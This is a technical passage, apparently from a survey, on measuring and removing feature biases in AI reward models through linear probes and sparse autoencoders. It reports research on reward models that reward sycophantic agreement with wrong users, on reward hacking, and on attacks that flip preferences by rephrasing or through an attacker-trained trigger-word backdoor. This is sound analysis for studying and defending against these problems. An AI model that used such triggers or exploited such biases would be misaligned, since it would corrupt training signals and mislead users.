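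They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If verbosity had no value, the count would be the same for concise and verbose solutions. The table gives the verbose accuracy minus the concise accuracy, in percentage points. It also gives the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a general benchmark they did not use to build the probe.

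| Reward model | Verbosity gap before | Verbosity gap after | Length correlation before | Length correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 0.267 | 0.305 |

DeBERTa rewarded verbosity, while the four newer models penalised it. Fein and colleagues attribute this difference to developers curating training data to remove a length bias. Removing the length direction shrank the reward gap between verbose and concise answers in all five models. On RewardBench2, it also nearly eliminated DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward, so the direction found on mathematics problems also captured length in other kinds of text.

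In the newer models, the correlation between reward and length rose slightly, away from zero. This fits the mathematics results, since removing a penalty on verbosity raises the rewards of long responses. It also shows that the correlation does not measure the value of length, because the newer models penalised verbose solutions to a fixed problem yet gave longer responses higher rewards across RewardBench2. Longer responses there perhaps tend to be better or answer different prompts.

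Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids part of this problem. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and built new length probes from separate prompts. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the highest-scoring solution rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

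### Uncertainty and position

The uncertainty probe comes from pairs of responses that give the same answer to the same question, but one begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other begins "The answer is". Before the removal, hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to +1.8 points.

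The removal also changed preferences on ordinary text. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases in RewardBench2 where the preferred response changed, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale).

The preferences that remained after the removal give evidence about combinations. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version in 99.7% of cases when it ranked that answer first, and in 98.6% when it ranked a wrong answer higher. After the removal, it preferred the direct version in 65.4% and 33.7% of cases, respectively. The model thus seems to have placed a large value on directness in both groups, which the probe removed, and a smaller value that depended on whether it rated the answer as right. A conjunctive value would produce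 this pattern, but the difference could also arise because the two groups contain different questions.

The position probes test for a preference for answers in a certain place in a list. For multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues built one direction for each position from A to D by moving the correct option and changing the letter in the response to match. For lists in running text, they contrasted prompts with the correct option first and prompts with it last, keeping the response identical.

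On multiple-choice versions of GSM8K problems, removal cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The other models changed much less, for example from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI and from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B. One reason may be that the pairs differ in their prompts, so a probe built from them can pick up a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt and never affects which response scores higher.

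### What the removal takes with it

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench2 to check whether removal damaged the models' general performance. Mean accuracy was 70.1% before removal and between 69.3% and 70.1% after, depending on the probe. They concluded that the loss was statistically below 5 points, a margin based on the spread among the leading models. The largest loss for any model with any of these probes was 2.2 points, for DeBERTa, which started at only 26.4%.

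Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so it can barely change even when their sizes change a lot. When the researchers removed the position directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B, its accuracy moved from 85.4% to 85.3%, but the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses fell from 10.68 to 6.94. Most responses in a general benchmark do not choose from a list, so these directions must also have carried a substantial part of the reward difference between good and bad responses. Reporting the whole change as the value of position would greatly overstate that value.

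A test of stated confidence shows the same problem. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured whether the model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. With α = 0.5, the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. The directions held useful information where the model's preferred label already tracked correctness.

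The researchers also tested whether each feature occupies a single direction. They trained a logistic regression to separate the two sides of the pairs, removed the direction it found, and trained another. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Feature | AUC before removal, range over five models | AUC after removing one direction |
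|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Style of particular language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong users vs. with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

For uncertainty and position, one direction accounted for nearly all the separation. Length in the smallest Skywork model was an exception, with an AUC of 0.77 after the direction was removed. This test took the direction from a logistic regression, so the results do not show that the difference-of-means probe removes the same information.

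The table also fits poorly with how Fein and colleagues classify style. They group it with the features that resist a linear fix, but the AUC for style falls almost to chance after one removal, much as it does for position.

### Agreement with the user

The clearest failure was on sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to each question, and kept the questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it to the correct answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The models chose correct suggestions in 60% to 99.6% of cases.

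Fein and colleagues then built a probe from responses that agreed or disagreed with the suggestion, and removed the probe's direction. Averaged over the five models and four question sets, agreement with wrong users fell only from 44% to 38%. On questions the models got wrong by themselves, agreement with right users fell from 51% to 27%. For the AllenAI model on GSM8K, agreement with wrong users rose from 76% to 89%, while agreement with right users fell from 96% to 28%. They conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals.

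One interpretation comes from the agreement example at the start, where agreement is worth −0.6 when the user is wrong and +1.8 when the user is right. A probe built from equal numbers of both cases measures the average, +0.6. If agreement moves the state equally far along p in both cases, removing the probe lowers the two values to −1.2 and +1.2. Subtracting a constant cannot reduce the reward for agreeing with wrong users without also reducing the reward for agreeing with right users. Fein and colleagues did not measure the two values separately, so their results do not confirm this interpretation. A uniform reduction also cannot explain why AllenAI agreed with wrong users more often after the removal, which could happen if the probe also captured some correctness.

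The test's design explains part of the loss. If a model gets a question wrong without help, it can reach the right answer by following the user, so a perfect removal of agreement would also remove this benefit. The small drop in agreement with wrong users is therefore better evidence that the removal failed than the large drop in agreement with right users.

The classifier in the last row of the AUC table compares states from different prompts, so the free reward level of each prompt can mask a difference between the value of agreeing with right users and the value of agreeing with wrong users. Fein and colleagues take the near-chance AUC to mean that the two kinds of agreement share a direction, but this masking could also explain it. A fairer test would first subtract the state of a disagreeing response to the same prompt.

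### When the pairs differ in more than one feature

Suppose that feature A differs in every pair and that another feature, C, also tends to be on the A side. Let q be the share of A-side responses with C minus the share of other responses with C. If A and C move the final state by u_A and u_C, the mean difference is

δ = u_A + q u_C

and the measured value is w_r · u_A + q (w_r · u_C). If length is worth −0.5, useful detail is worth +1.0, and detail appears in 80% of long answers but only 20% of short ones, then q = 0.6 and length appears to be worth −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1. The sign is wrong, and removing the probe would also remove part of the reward for detail.

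Such contamination is hard to avoid in practice. Fein and colleagues got verbose solutions by asking for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, so their length probe partly detects explanation. Hedging is also mixed with length in their data, because the hedged answers are seven words longer than the direct ones.

One remedy is to balance the pairs so that q = 0. Another is to measure C as well and estimate both weights together. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's linear reliance on a list of features Φ as

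g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r]

where E is the average over a chosen set of responses. These are ordinary regression weights, and the inverse matrix corrects for correlations among the listed features. A feature that is missing from the list can still distort the result, and g changes with the set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues accordingly describe the measure as associational rather than causal.

### The concept test in reward-lens

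Nadaf applied difference-of-means probes to six concepts. For each concept, he measured the cosine between the unit concept vector v and w_r. He also added αv to the state at the last token for six values of α between −2 and 2, and fitted a line to the changes in reward. The last column of the table is the slope of this line divided by the cosine.

| Concept (Skywork) | Cosine with w_r | Slope | Slope / cosine |
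|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The curves were almost perfectly straight, which Nadaf considers strong evidence that the agreement concept is locally a linear direction. The nearly constant ratio suggests a simpler explanation. The library adds the vector at the final layer by default, and Nadaf gives no other layer for this test. After the final layer, only the normalisation and the linear head remain. If the added vector is short compared with the state, the scale ρ hardly changes, and with roughly even gains the reward changes by about

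Δr ≈ α · cos(v, w_r) · ‖w_r‖ / ρ

This is a straight line for any vector, including a random one, and the ratio of slope to cosine is the same for all of them, so the slopes give almost no information beyond the cosines. If Nadaf had added the vectors at an earlier layer, the remaining layers would probably have transformed them differently, and a constant ratio would have been surprising.

In ArmoRM the ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. The simple formula does not apply there, because Nadaf again used the plain average of the objectives.

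All six concept vectors probably share a component, such as general response quality, that has little to do with their names and contaminates their cosines. The vectors for hedging and confidence both have cosines of about +0.25 with Skywork's reward direction, even though the two concepts are near opposites. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

Direct comparisons also gave the opposite sign to the cosines in Nadaf's small tests on Skywork. The confident version of a response scored lower than the hedged one on average across two pairs, and the longer version scored lower in three pairs, although both concepts have positive cosines. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, a cosine has the same sign as the average reward gap in the pairs used to compute it, so the two sets of pairs must differ in something other than the named feature.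 With so few pairs, neither sign is reliable.

### Correcting one feature can increase another

Correlations also matter when developers use a corrected reward model to train a chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing the reward for one unwanted feature can push the chatbot towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

A small example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows how this happens without any change in the second feature's weight. Suppose that the length, confidence and accuracy of a chatbot's responses are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Longer responses are less confident (correlation −0.5) and slightly more accurate (+0.25), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Training on a linear reward with weights c then moves the average features by Σc/β, where Σ is the correlation matrix and β, here 1, controls how close the chatbot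 stays to its starting point.

| Weights on length, confidence, accuracy | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | +0.75 | +0.50 | +1.25 |
| (0, 1, 1), after the correction | −0.25 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The correction makes responses shorter, as intended. But the reward for length had also limited confidence, so removing it doubles the gain in confidence and shrinks the gain in accuracy. If features of the chatbot's responses were correlated differently, the same correction could reduce confidence or raise accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence on correlations to prove that no score calculated on a fixed benchmark, even with access to the true reward, can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one.

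They also tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against Skywork-Llama-8B with reinforcement learning. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens and did four training runs for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the chatbot's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and how often the chatbot gave in to users stayed the same.

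Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear that a reward for confidence was responsible. Shorter answers may be less accurate because they leave out reasoning, and the rise in confidence was small. The experiment also penalized length directly instead of using a probe.

The evidence for the length probe is mixed. Each reward model selected the best of 64 responses to AlpacaEval prompts, with and without the correction. On a length-adjusted measure, the corrected model's choices beat the uncorrected model's for four of the five models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The correction made the AllenAI model's choices worse, with a win rate of 46.2%, even though the model's correlation with length had moved closer to zero.

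Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction by measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses that the reward model selects or trains a chatbot to write, as well as their correctness. None of the 30 corrections they surveyed was published with enough of these measurements to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

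## Finding unnamed features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that the researcher hasn't thought to look for. It breaks the reward model's internal states into a long list of directions without using labels, and the researcher then finds out which directions change the reward and what they detect. A probe, by contrast, measures a feature that the researcher already has in mind. If a reward model penalises web addresses or rewards the words "no problem", nobody is likely to build the pairs of responses that would reveal it.

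### Training the autoencoder

The researcher first runs the reward model on a large body of text and records the state x at one layer, often at millions of tokens. The autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns x into a vector of activations z, and the decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = g(W(x − c)),  x̂ = c + Σ_i z_i d_i

W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a constant vector, and g sets negative or small entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, with an activation z_i that varies from text to text and a fixed direction d_i. There are far more latents than entries in x. For example, *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 latents for states with 2,048 entries.

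Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most activations at zero. Some autoencoders achieve this sparsity by penalising the sum of the activations. Others, including the one in *SAFER*, keep only the k largest for each state. With k = 64, the autoencoder approximates every state as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of at most 64 directions.

Researchers hope that a short description of this kind uses recognisable properties, such as "refuses a request" or "contains code". Training optimises only for short and accurate descriptions, so a given latent may not have a clear meaning.

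### The reward as a sum over latents

Suppose that the autoencoder reads the final state h. Whatever it fails to rebuild is the error ε = h − ĥ. Substituting h = c + Σ_i z_i d_i + ε into the formula for the reward head gives

r = (b + w_r · c) + Σ_i z_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · ε

The first bracket is the same for every response. Each latent contributes its activation times the projection of its direction onto w_r, and the last term is the part of the reward that no latent explains. If the autoencoder reads the state before the final normalisation, w replaces w_r and every term must be divided by ρ, as in the split across components.

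Take the reward direction w_r = (1, −0.5) from the earlier probe example, with b and c zero, and a dictionary of three latents:

| Latent | Direction | w_r · d | Activation, preferred | Activation, rejected | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct answer | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Apology | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Error term | | | | | +0.7 |

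For the preferred response, the latents rebuild the state as (5, 4). The true state is (5.2, 3.6), so the error is (0.2, −0.4), which raises the reward by 0.4 to 3.4. For the rejected response, the latents rebuild the state as (3, 6). The true state is (2.9, 6.4), and the error lowers the reward by 0.3 to −0.3. The gap between the two rewards is 3.7.

The most active latent, explanation, adds 1.0 to both rewards and so nothing to the gap, which shows that a highly active latent can be unimportant to a comparison. The reconstruction error accounts for at most 0.5% of the squared length of either state, but for 19% of the reward gap. Training penalizes errors in all directions equally, whereas the reward depends on one direction, so a small overall error can still remove much of the information the reward head uses. A published list of latents and their contributions should therefore include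 the error's contribution, w_r · ε. Adding the error in the reward to the training objective would push the autoencoder to keep that information.

### Latents at earlier layers

The product z_i (w_r · d_i) directly measures a feature's contribution to the reward only at the end of the network, when just the normalisation and the head remain. At earlier layers, like component attribution, it misses any contribution the feature makes through later blocks.

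At such layers, the most reliable measure is ablation. The researcher removes the latent's contribution, runs the rest of the network, and records the drop in reward:

Δ_i = r(x) − r(x − z_i d_i)

This takes a separate run for every latent and every text. A faster estimate uses the gradient G of the reward with respect to x, which measures how the reward responds to a small change in the state. One backward pass gives the estimate z_i (G · d_i) for all latents. At the final state, G equals w_r, so the estimate matches the direct formula. Latents at earlier tokens can also affect the reward through attention, so the researcher sums the estimates over all tokens.

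The gradient estimate can be far off when later layers are non-linear. Suppose they turn an activation z into a reward of max(0, z − 3). At z = 4 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 4 × 1 = 4, but removing the latent lowers the reward by only 1. Averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the full activation can reduce this error. At z = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 the gradients are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.25, so the estimate becomes 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is correct.

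Some studies ablate a latent by subtracting z_i d_i from the original state, which leaves the error ε in place. Others replace the whole state with the autoencoder's reconstruction without that latent, so the change in reward also includes the effect of losing ε. Measuring the reward with the full reconstruction, with no latent removed, separates the two effects.

### An early study of a preference model

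In 2024 researchers applied these steps to a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on each of six layers, estimated every latent's effect with a four-step gradient average, and then ablated the top 300 one at a time. Ablating all 32,000 would have taken roughly a hundred times as much compute.

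Many of the values found with sparse autoencoders were superficial. One latent was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Latents for parts of web addresses lowered the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the reward, and so did telling the user that they were right and the earlier answer was wrong.

The latents rarely explained a whole reward difference. Even with the five strongest latents for web addresses removed, the reward model still scored responses containing addresses below an unrelated fact about Paris. One reason is that an autoencoder may split a property among several latents with similar directions, so removing one of them understates the property's value. The study also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000. Some latents seemed to respond to film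 titles and famous people, but tests with edited prompts did not confirm this.

### What a label covers

Latents don't come with names, so a language model usually reads the passages where a latent is most active and writes a short description. Researchers then use that description to refer to the latent in tables and arguments.

The choice of passages can distort the description. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained autoencoders on small Pythia language models, including one fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews, and asked GPT-4 to describe the latents. In the fine-tuned model, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films. So did 13 descriptions for the original model, although there was no particular reason for a quarter of its latents to concern films. All the passages came from film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish "negative opinion"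 from "negative opinion of a film". These models generated text rather than rewards, but work on reward models often uses the same labelling procedure.

A label based only on a latent's strongest activations can also miss most of what the latent adds to the reward. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on 1% of responses and 1 on another 50%. The strong activations contribute 0.1 to its average activation and the weak ones contribute 0.5, so the label would describe only a sixth of what the latent adds to the reward on average. Sampling passages from the whole range of activations would avoid this.

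### Safety-related latents

Shi and colleagues searched for latents connected with safety in two reward models, which they trained from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from safety datasets. They read the state three-quarters of the way through the network. For each latent, they added up its activations over all preferred responses (a⁺) and all rejected ones (a⁻), at the last token of each sentence, and computed

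s_i = (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻) / (a_i⁺ + a_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average total activation of a latent. It prevents rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked latents for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the 32 latents with a rating of 5 formed the final set. On a sample of 500 latents, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators in over 80% of cases and never differed by more than two points.

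The score s_i measures whether a latent distinguishes preferred from rejected responses. It is computed without w_r or a gradient, so it does not show whether the reward depends on the latent. A label cannot show this either, and it can be misleading. The highest-ranked latent, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, which implies that it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as detecting content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, and a reader would infer the wrong sign from that description alone. Perhaps safe responses activate the latent because they name the harm when they refuse a request.

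To test the set, Shi and colleagues gave each training pair a safety score. The score was higher when the preferred response activated the latents with positive s_i more, and those with negative s_i less, than the rejected response did. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels in the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and trained new reward models. The table compares these models' accuracy on two parts of RewardBench with that of models trained after swapping labels in random pairs or in the pairs with the largest reward gaps.

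| Labels swapped in 5% of pairs | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Largest reward gaps | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Highest latent scores | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Swapping by latent score reduced safety performance the most and did not reduce chat performance. Removing the pairs with the lowest scores had a much smaller effect. At the best setting, which removed 4% of the pairs, safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. With random removals of different sizes, the smaller model's accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 93.0%, so part of this gain could be noise.

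The swapping test is good evidence that the latents identify which pairs teach a model about safety. It is weaker evidence about feature values, because the damage occurred in newly trained models and nobody changed the latents in the original one. A text classifier that recognises clear refusals might have picked many of the same pairs.

### Removing format latents

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) intervened on the latents themselves to counter reward models' tendency to favour Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 responses with Markdown, each paired with a version with the same words but no markup. *SteerRM* set to zero the ten latents whose activation rose most strongly and consistently with markup, then replaced the original state with the decoder's output.

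The table gives the average accuracy on RM-Bench of six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench is a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The last row shows a simpler method that skips the autoencoder and subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain states at each target layer.

| | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Incorrect answer better formatted |
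|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten latents set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

The difference between the first and last columns shows how much formatting influences the choice. It fell from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so the ten latents accounted for about 30% of the influence. Where the formatting was the same, the score fell by about one point.

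The last row is not enough to support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that sparse decomposition is necessary for removing a bias, because the simpler method they tested was unusually crude. It subtracted the same vector from every state, plain or formatted, at several layers. The null-space projection that Fein and colleagues used, also without an autoencoder, reduced general accuracy far less.

The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the ordinary Llama language model. They reconstructed the reward models' states well in layers 0 to 9, where replacing the states with their reconstructions changed a response's reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. Beyond layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude, probably because preference training had changed the later layers more. The researchers therefore searched only the first ten layers. Most of the top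 candidates were in layers 1 to 3, but later layers may also contain format latents that these autoencoders couldn't be used to find.

One of the chosen latents, in layer 3, responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type. A language model had labelled it "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", apparently because the examples that activated it most strongly included property advertisements.

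Skywork and Tulu share a base model and so probably share many early latents, but their later layers appear to give those latents different values. When Sun and colleagues applied the latents chosen for Skywork to the Tulu reward model, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the incorrect answer was better formatted, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer was. Tulu was now more accurate when the formatting favoured the wrong answer. With latents chosen for Tulu itself, the two accuracies were 44.2% and 86.4%.

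### Manipulated responses and the cost of reconstruction

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines what happens inside a reward model when its preference is reversed by a change that preserves meaning. It tested three kinds of change on four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-4o rephrased the words the reward was most sensitive to until the preference flipped. The second added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. The third added a trigger word to the prompt of a model that an attacker had trained to reverse its preferences whenever that word appeared.

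The next test used a small classifier to distinguish manipulated pairs from ordinary ones, based on states from layer 12. For rephrased HH-RLHF pairs and the newer 8B Skywork model, its accuracy was 50.9% with the raw states and 94.6% with the latents. The latents are calculated from the raw states, so they cannot contain new information. Part of the advantage may come from averaging over tokens. Values of +3 at one token and −3 at another average to zero in the raw state, but a latent that sets negative values to zero averages 1.5. Other non-linear functions of the states could keep the same information without being sparse or readable.

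The first repair suppressed the latents whose activation rose most under manipulation. It restored 95.1% of the preferences that the trigger word had reversed in the HH-RLHF test. For the 8B Skywork model on the same dataset, it restored only 29.5% of the preferences that rephrasing had reversed. This difference makes sense if a trigger word activates a few latents while rephrasing affects many latents slightly.

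Suppression also lowered the better models' scores on RewardBench2. The 8B Skywork model fell from 87.0% to between 80.4% and 81.4%, and the 4B version fell from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%. Each range covers four tests that selected latents on different manipulations and datasets, but each model's losses were almost the same across them. All four tests replaced the state with its reconstruction, which discarded the error term, and this is the likely cause of the losses. In the 4B model, that term seems to have contained much of the information the model uses to judge ordinary answers.

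The second repair supports this explanation. It left the reward model unchanged and added a weighted sum of normalised latents to the reward as a correction. In the same four tests, the 4B model scored between 82.6% and 84.3% on RewardBench2. On HH-RLHF, the correction restored 95.2% of the 4B model's preferences that added phrases had reversed, but only 33.3% of those that rephrasing had reversed. But training also pushed the correction towards zero on ordinary pairs, so keeping the error term was not the only difference between the two repairs.

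### When a latent tracks something simpler

Selecting latents by comparing good and bad responses has a weakness, which Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tested on reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, then trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read them. Llama 3.1 8B is an ordinary language model, and rewards were used only to choose the texts, so the results are about selecting latents, not about the values of any reward model.

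The full set of 16,384 latents did not separate the two groups. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for mixed groups and near 1 for clearly distinct ones, was 0.005. The score rose to 0.79 with only the latents that distinguished the groups, mapped into two dimensions.

Nagilla and colleagues showed that much simpler information also separates high-reward solutions from the others, so a result like this may not be a discovery of "reasoning features". A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. One that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the final answer was boxed reached 0.70. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others. No latent in a public autoencoder trained on general text passed the selection threshold.

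They conclude that the latents mostly measured whether a solution was complete. The evidence for a simple textual difference is strong, but the evidence that it is completeness is weaker. The AUC for the three facts about form had an uncertainty of ±0.20, and deleting words related to answers and structure left the text classifier at 0.83. Topic or difficulty could also explain some of the separation.

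The jump from 0.005 to 0.79 also depends on using the same texts to choose and test the latents. If none of the 16,384 latents were related to the groups, about 16 would still pass a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Choosing latents on one half of the data and measuring the separation on the other half removes this bias.

The same risk applies to the contrast scores in *SAFER*, while *SteerRM* reduces it by keeping the words of each pair the same. In a reward model, a confound can make a latent's name wrong even though its value is real. For example, if the model gives a higher reward for a boxed answer, a latent for boxed answers has a real value even if it is wrongly named "good reasoning". The formula with w_r measures that value correctly under either name, but it can't show which name is right.

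### Reward models that score from latents

The error term disappears if the reward model can only use the latents. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a model, called SARM. They trained an autoencoder at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the layers above it, and attached a linear head to the latents:

r = Σ_i z_i w_i

The head and the remaining lower layers were then trained on preference pairs while the encoder stayed fixed. For an 8B model with 4,096 entries in its state, the encoder has 65,536 latents, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The sum is exact.

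This version of SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. The most direct comparison is the 8B Skywork-v0.2 model, because SARM was trained on Skywork's v0.2 preference data. That model scored 71.8%. SARM did better on four of the benchmark's six parts and worse on factuality and safety. Readable scoring therefore need not reduce accuracy, although newer ordinary models do much better, such as the 8B Skywork model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which scored 87.0%. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5% and 64.2%. The large version scored 68.4% with a randomly initialised encoder, so starting from a trained dictionary added 5.2 points.

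A SARM weight is easier to calculate than to interpret. The latent labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.0008, but this doesn't establish that the model prefers more calculation. The latent is probably active in nearly every response to a mathematics question, so its contribution would cancel when two such responses are compared. Another latent, labelled "ethical considerations", was active on a polite closing invitation to ask further questions, which has little to do with ethics.

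Zhang and colleagues also chose the latent that best distinguished preferred from rejected responses on safety questions and multiplied its head weight by a constant. The rewards of safe responses to these questions rose visibly, while the reward distribution for all other responses hardly moved. They report shifts in the distributions, not a change in accuracy.

The rise follows from the formula, since multiplying w_i by m changes the reward by (m − 1) z_i w_i, which is zero wherever the latent is inactive. The experiment adds evidence about where the latent is active. But the "other" group combined unsafe responses to safety questions with responses to every other kind of question, so the other responses could have hidden a shift in the unsafe ones. If the edit raised the rewards of safe and unsafe responses equally, it would not change which one the model prefers.

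*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary for an existing language model to find the 128 latents that were active more often in preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. It projected the model's original state onto the directions of these 256 latents, rather than using their activations, and trained a small non-linear network to compute a reward from the projections. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma 2 9B with different inputs to that network.

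| Input to the reward network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the latents | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The chosen directions were almost as accurate as the complete state, but random directions came within three points. High accuracy is therefore only modest evidence that the network scores by the properties the latents are named for. The activations did worse than the projections on all three tasks, which fits the view that an autoencoder discards some information relevant to preferences.

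Liu and colleagues also used the models to filter training data for a chatbot. The version with chosen directions produced slightly better chatbots than the version with complete states. On safety, for example, they scored 79.9% compared with 78.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the chosen directions being less sensitive to changes in the kind of text. A latent doesn't have one fixed weight in either version, because the non-linear network can make the effect of each projection depend on the others.

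Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, do without an autoencoder and learn the factors together with the preferences. The reward is

r = Σ_k θ_k Φ_k

where θ_k is the strength of factor k in a response and Φ_k is its weight for all responses. Neither can be negative. The model treats both as uncertain, with a probability distribution for each, and starts from the assumption that most are close to zero. A response thus has a range of possible rewards instead of a single number.

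Because all terms are positive, a flaw can't have a negative value. A penalty of 1 for rudeness has to appear instead as a factor worth 1 that is present in polite responses. The two descriptions predict the same preferences because they differ only by a constant, but someone searching the second for a "rudeness" factor would not find one.

Duan and colleagues report that their model resists over-optimisation, in which a chatbot gains reward without getting better, and that it performs better on unfamiliar text than strong alternatives. They argue that pushing most factors towards zero removes misleading ones. This should work for factors that do little to predict the training preferences. But if annotators consistently preferred longer answers, length would help predict their preferences, and sparsity alone would give no reason to drop it.

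### Combinations inside a single latent

A sum over latents can include conjunctive value, even though it contains no products of features, because a single latent can stand for a combination of features. The 2024 study found a latent that was active on "No problem!" only when "Thank you" came before it.

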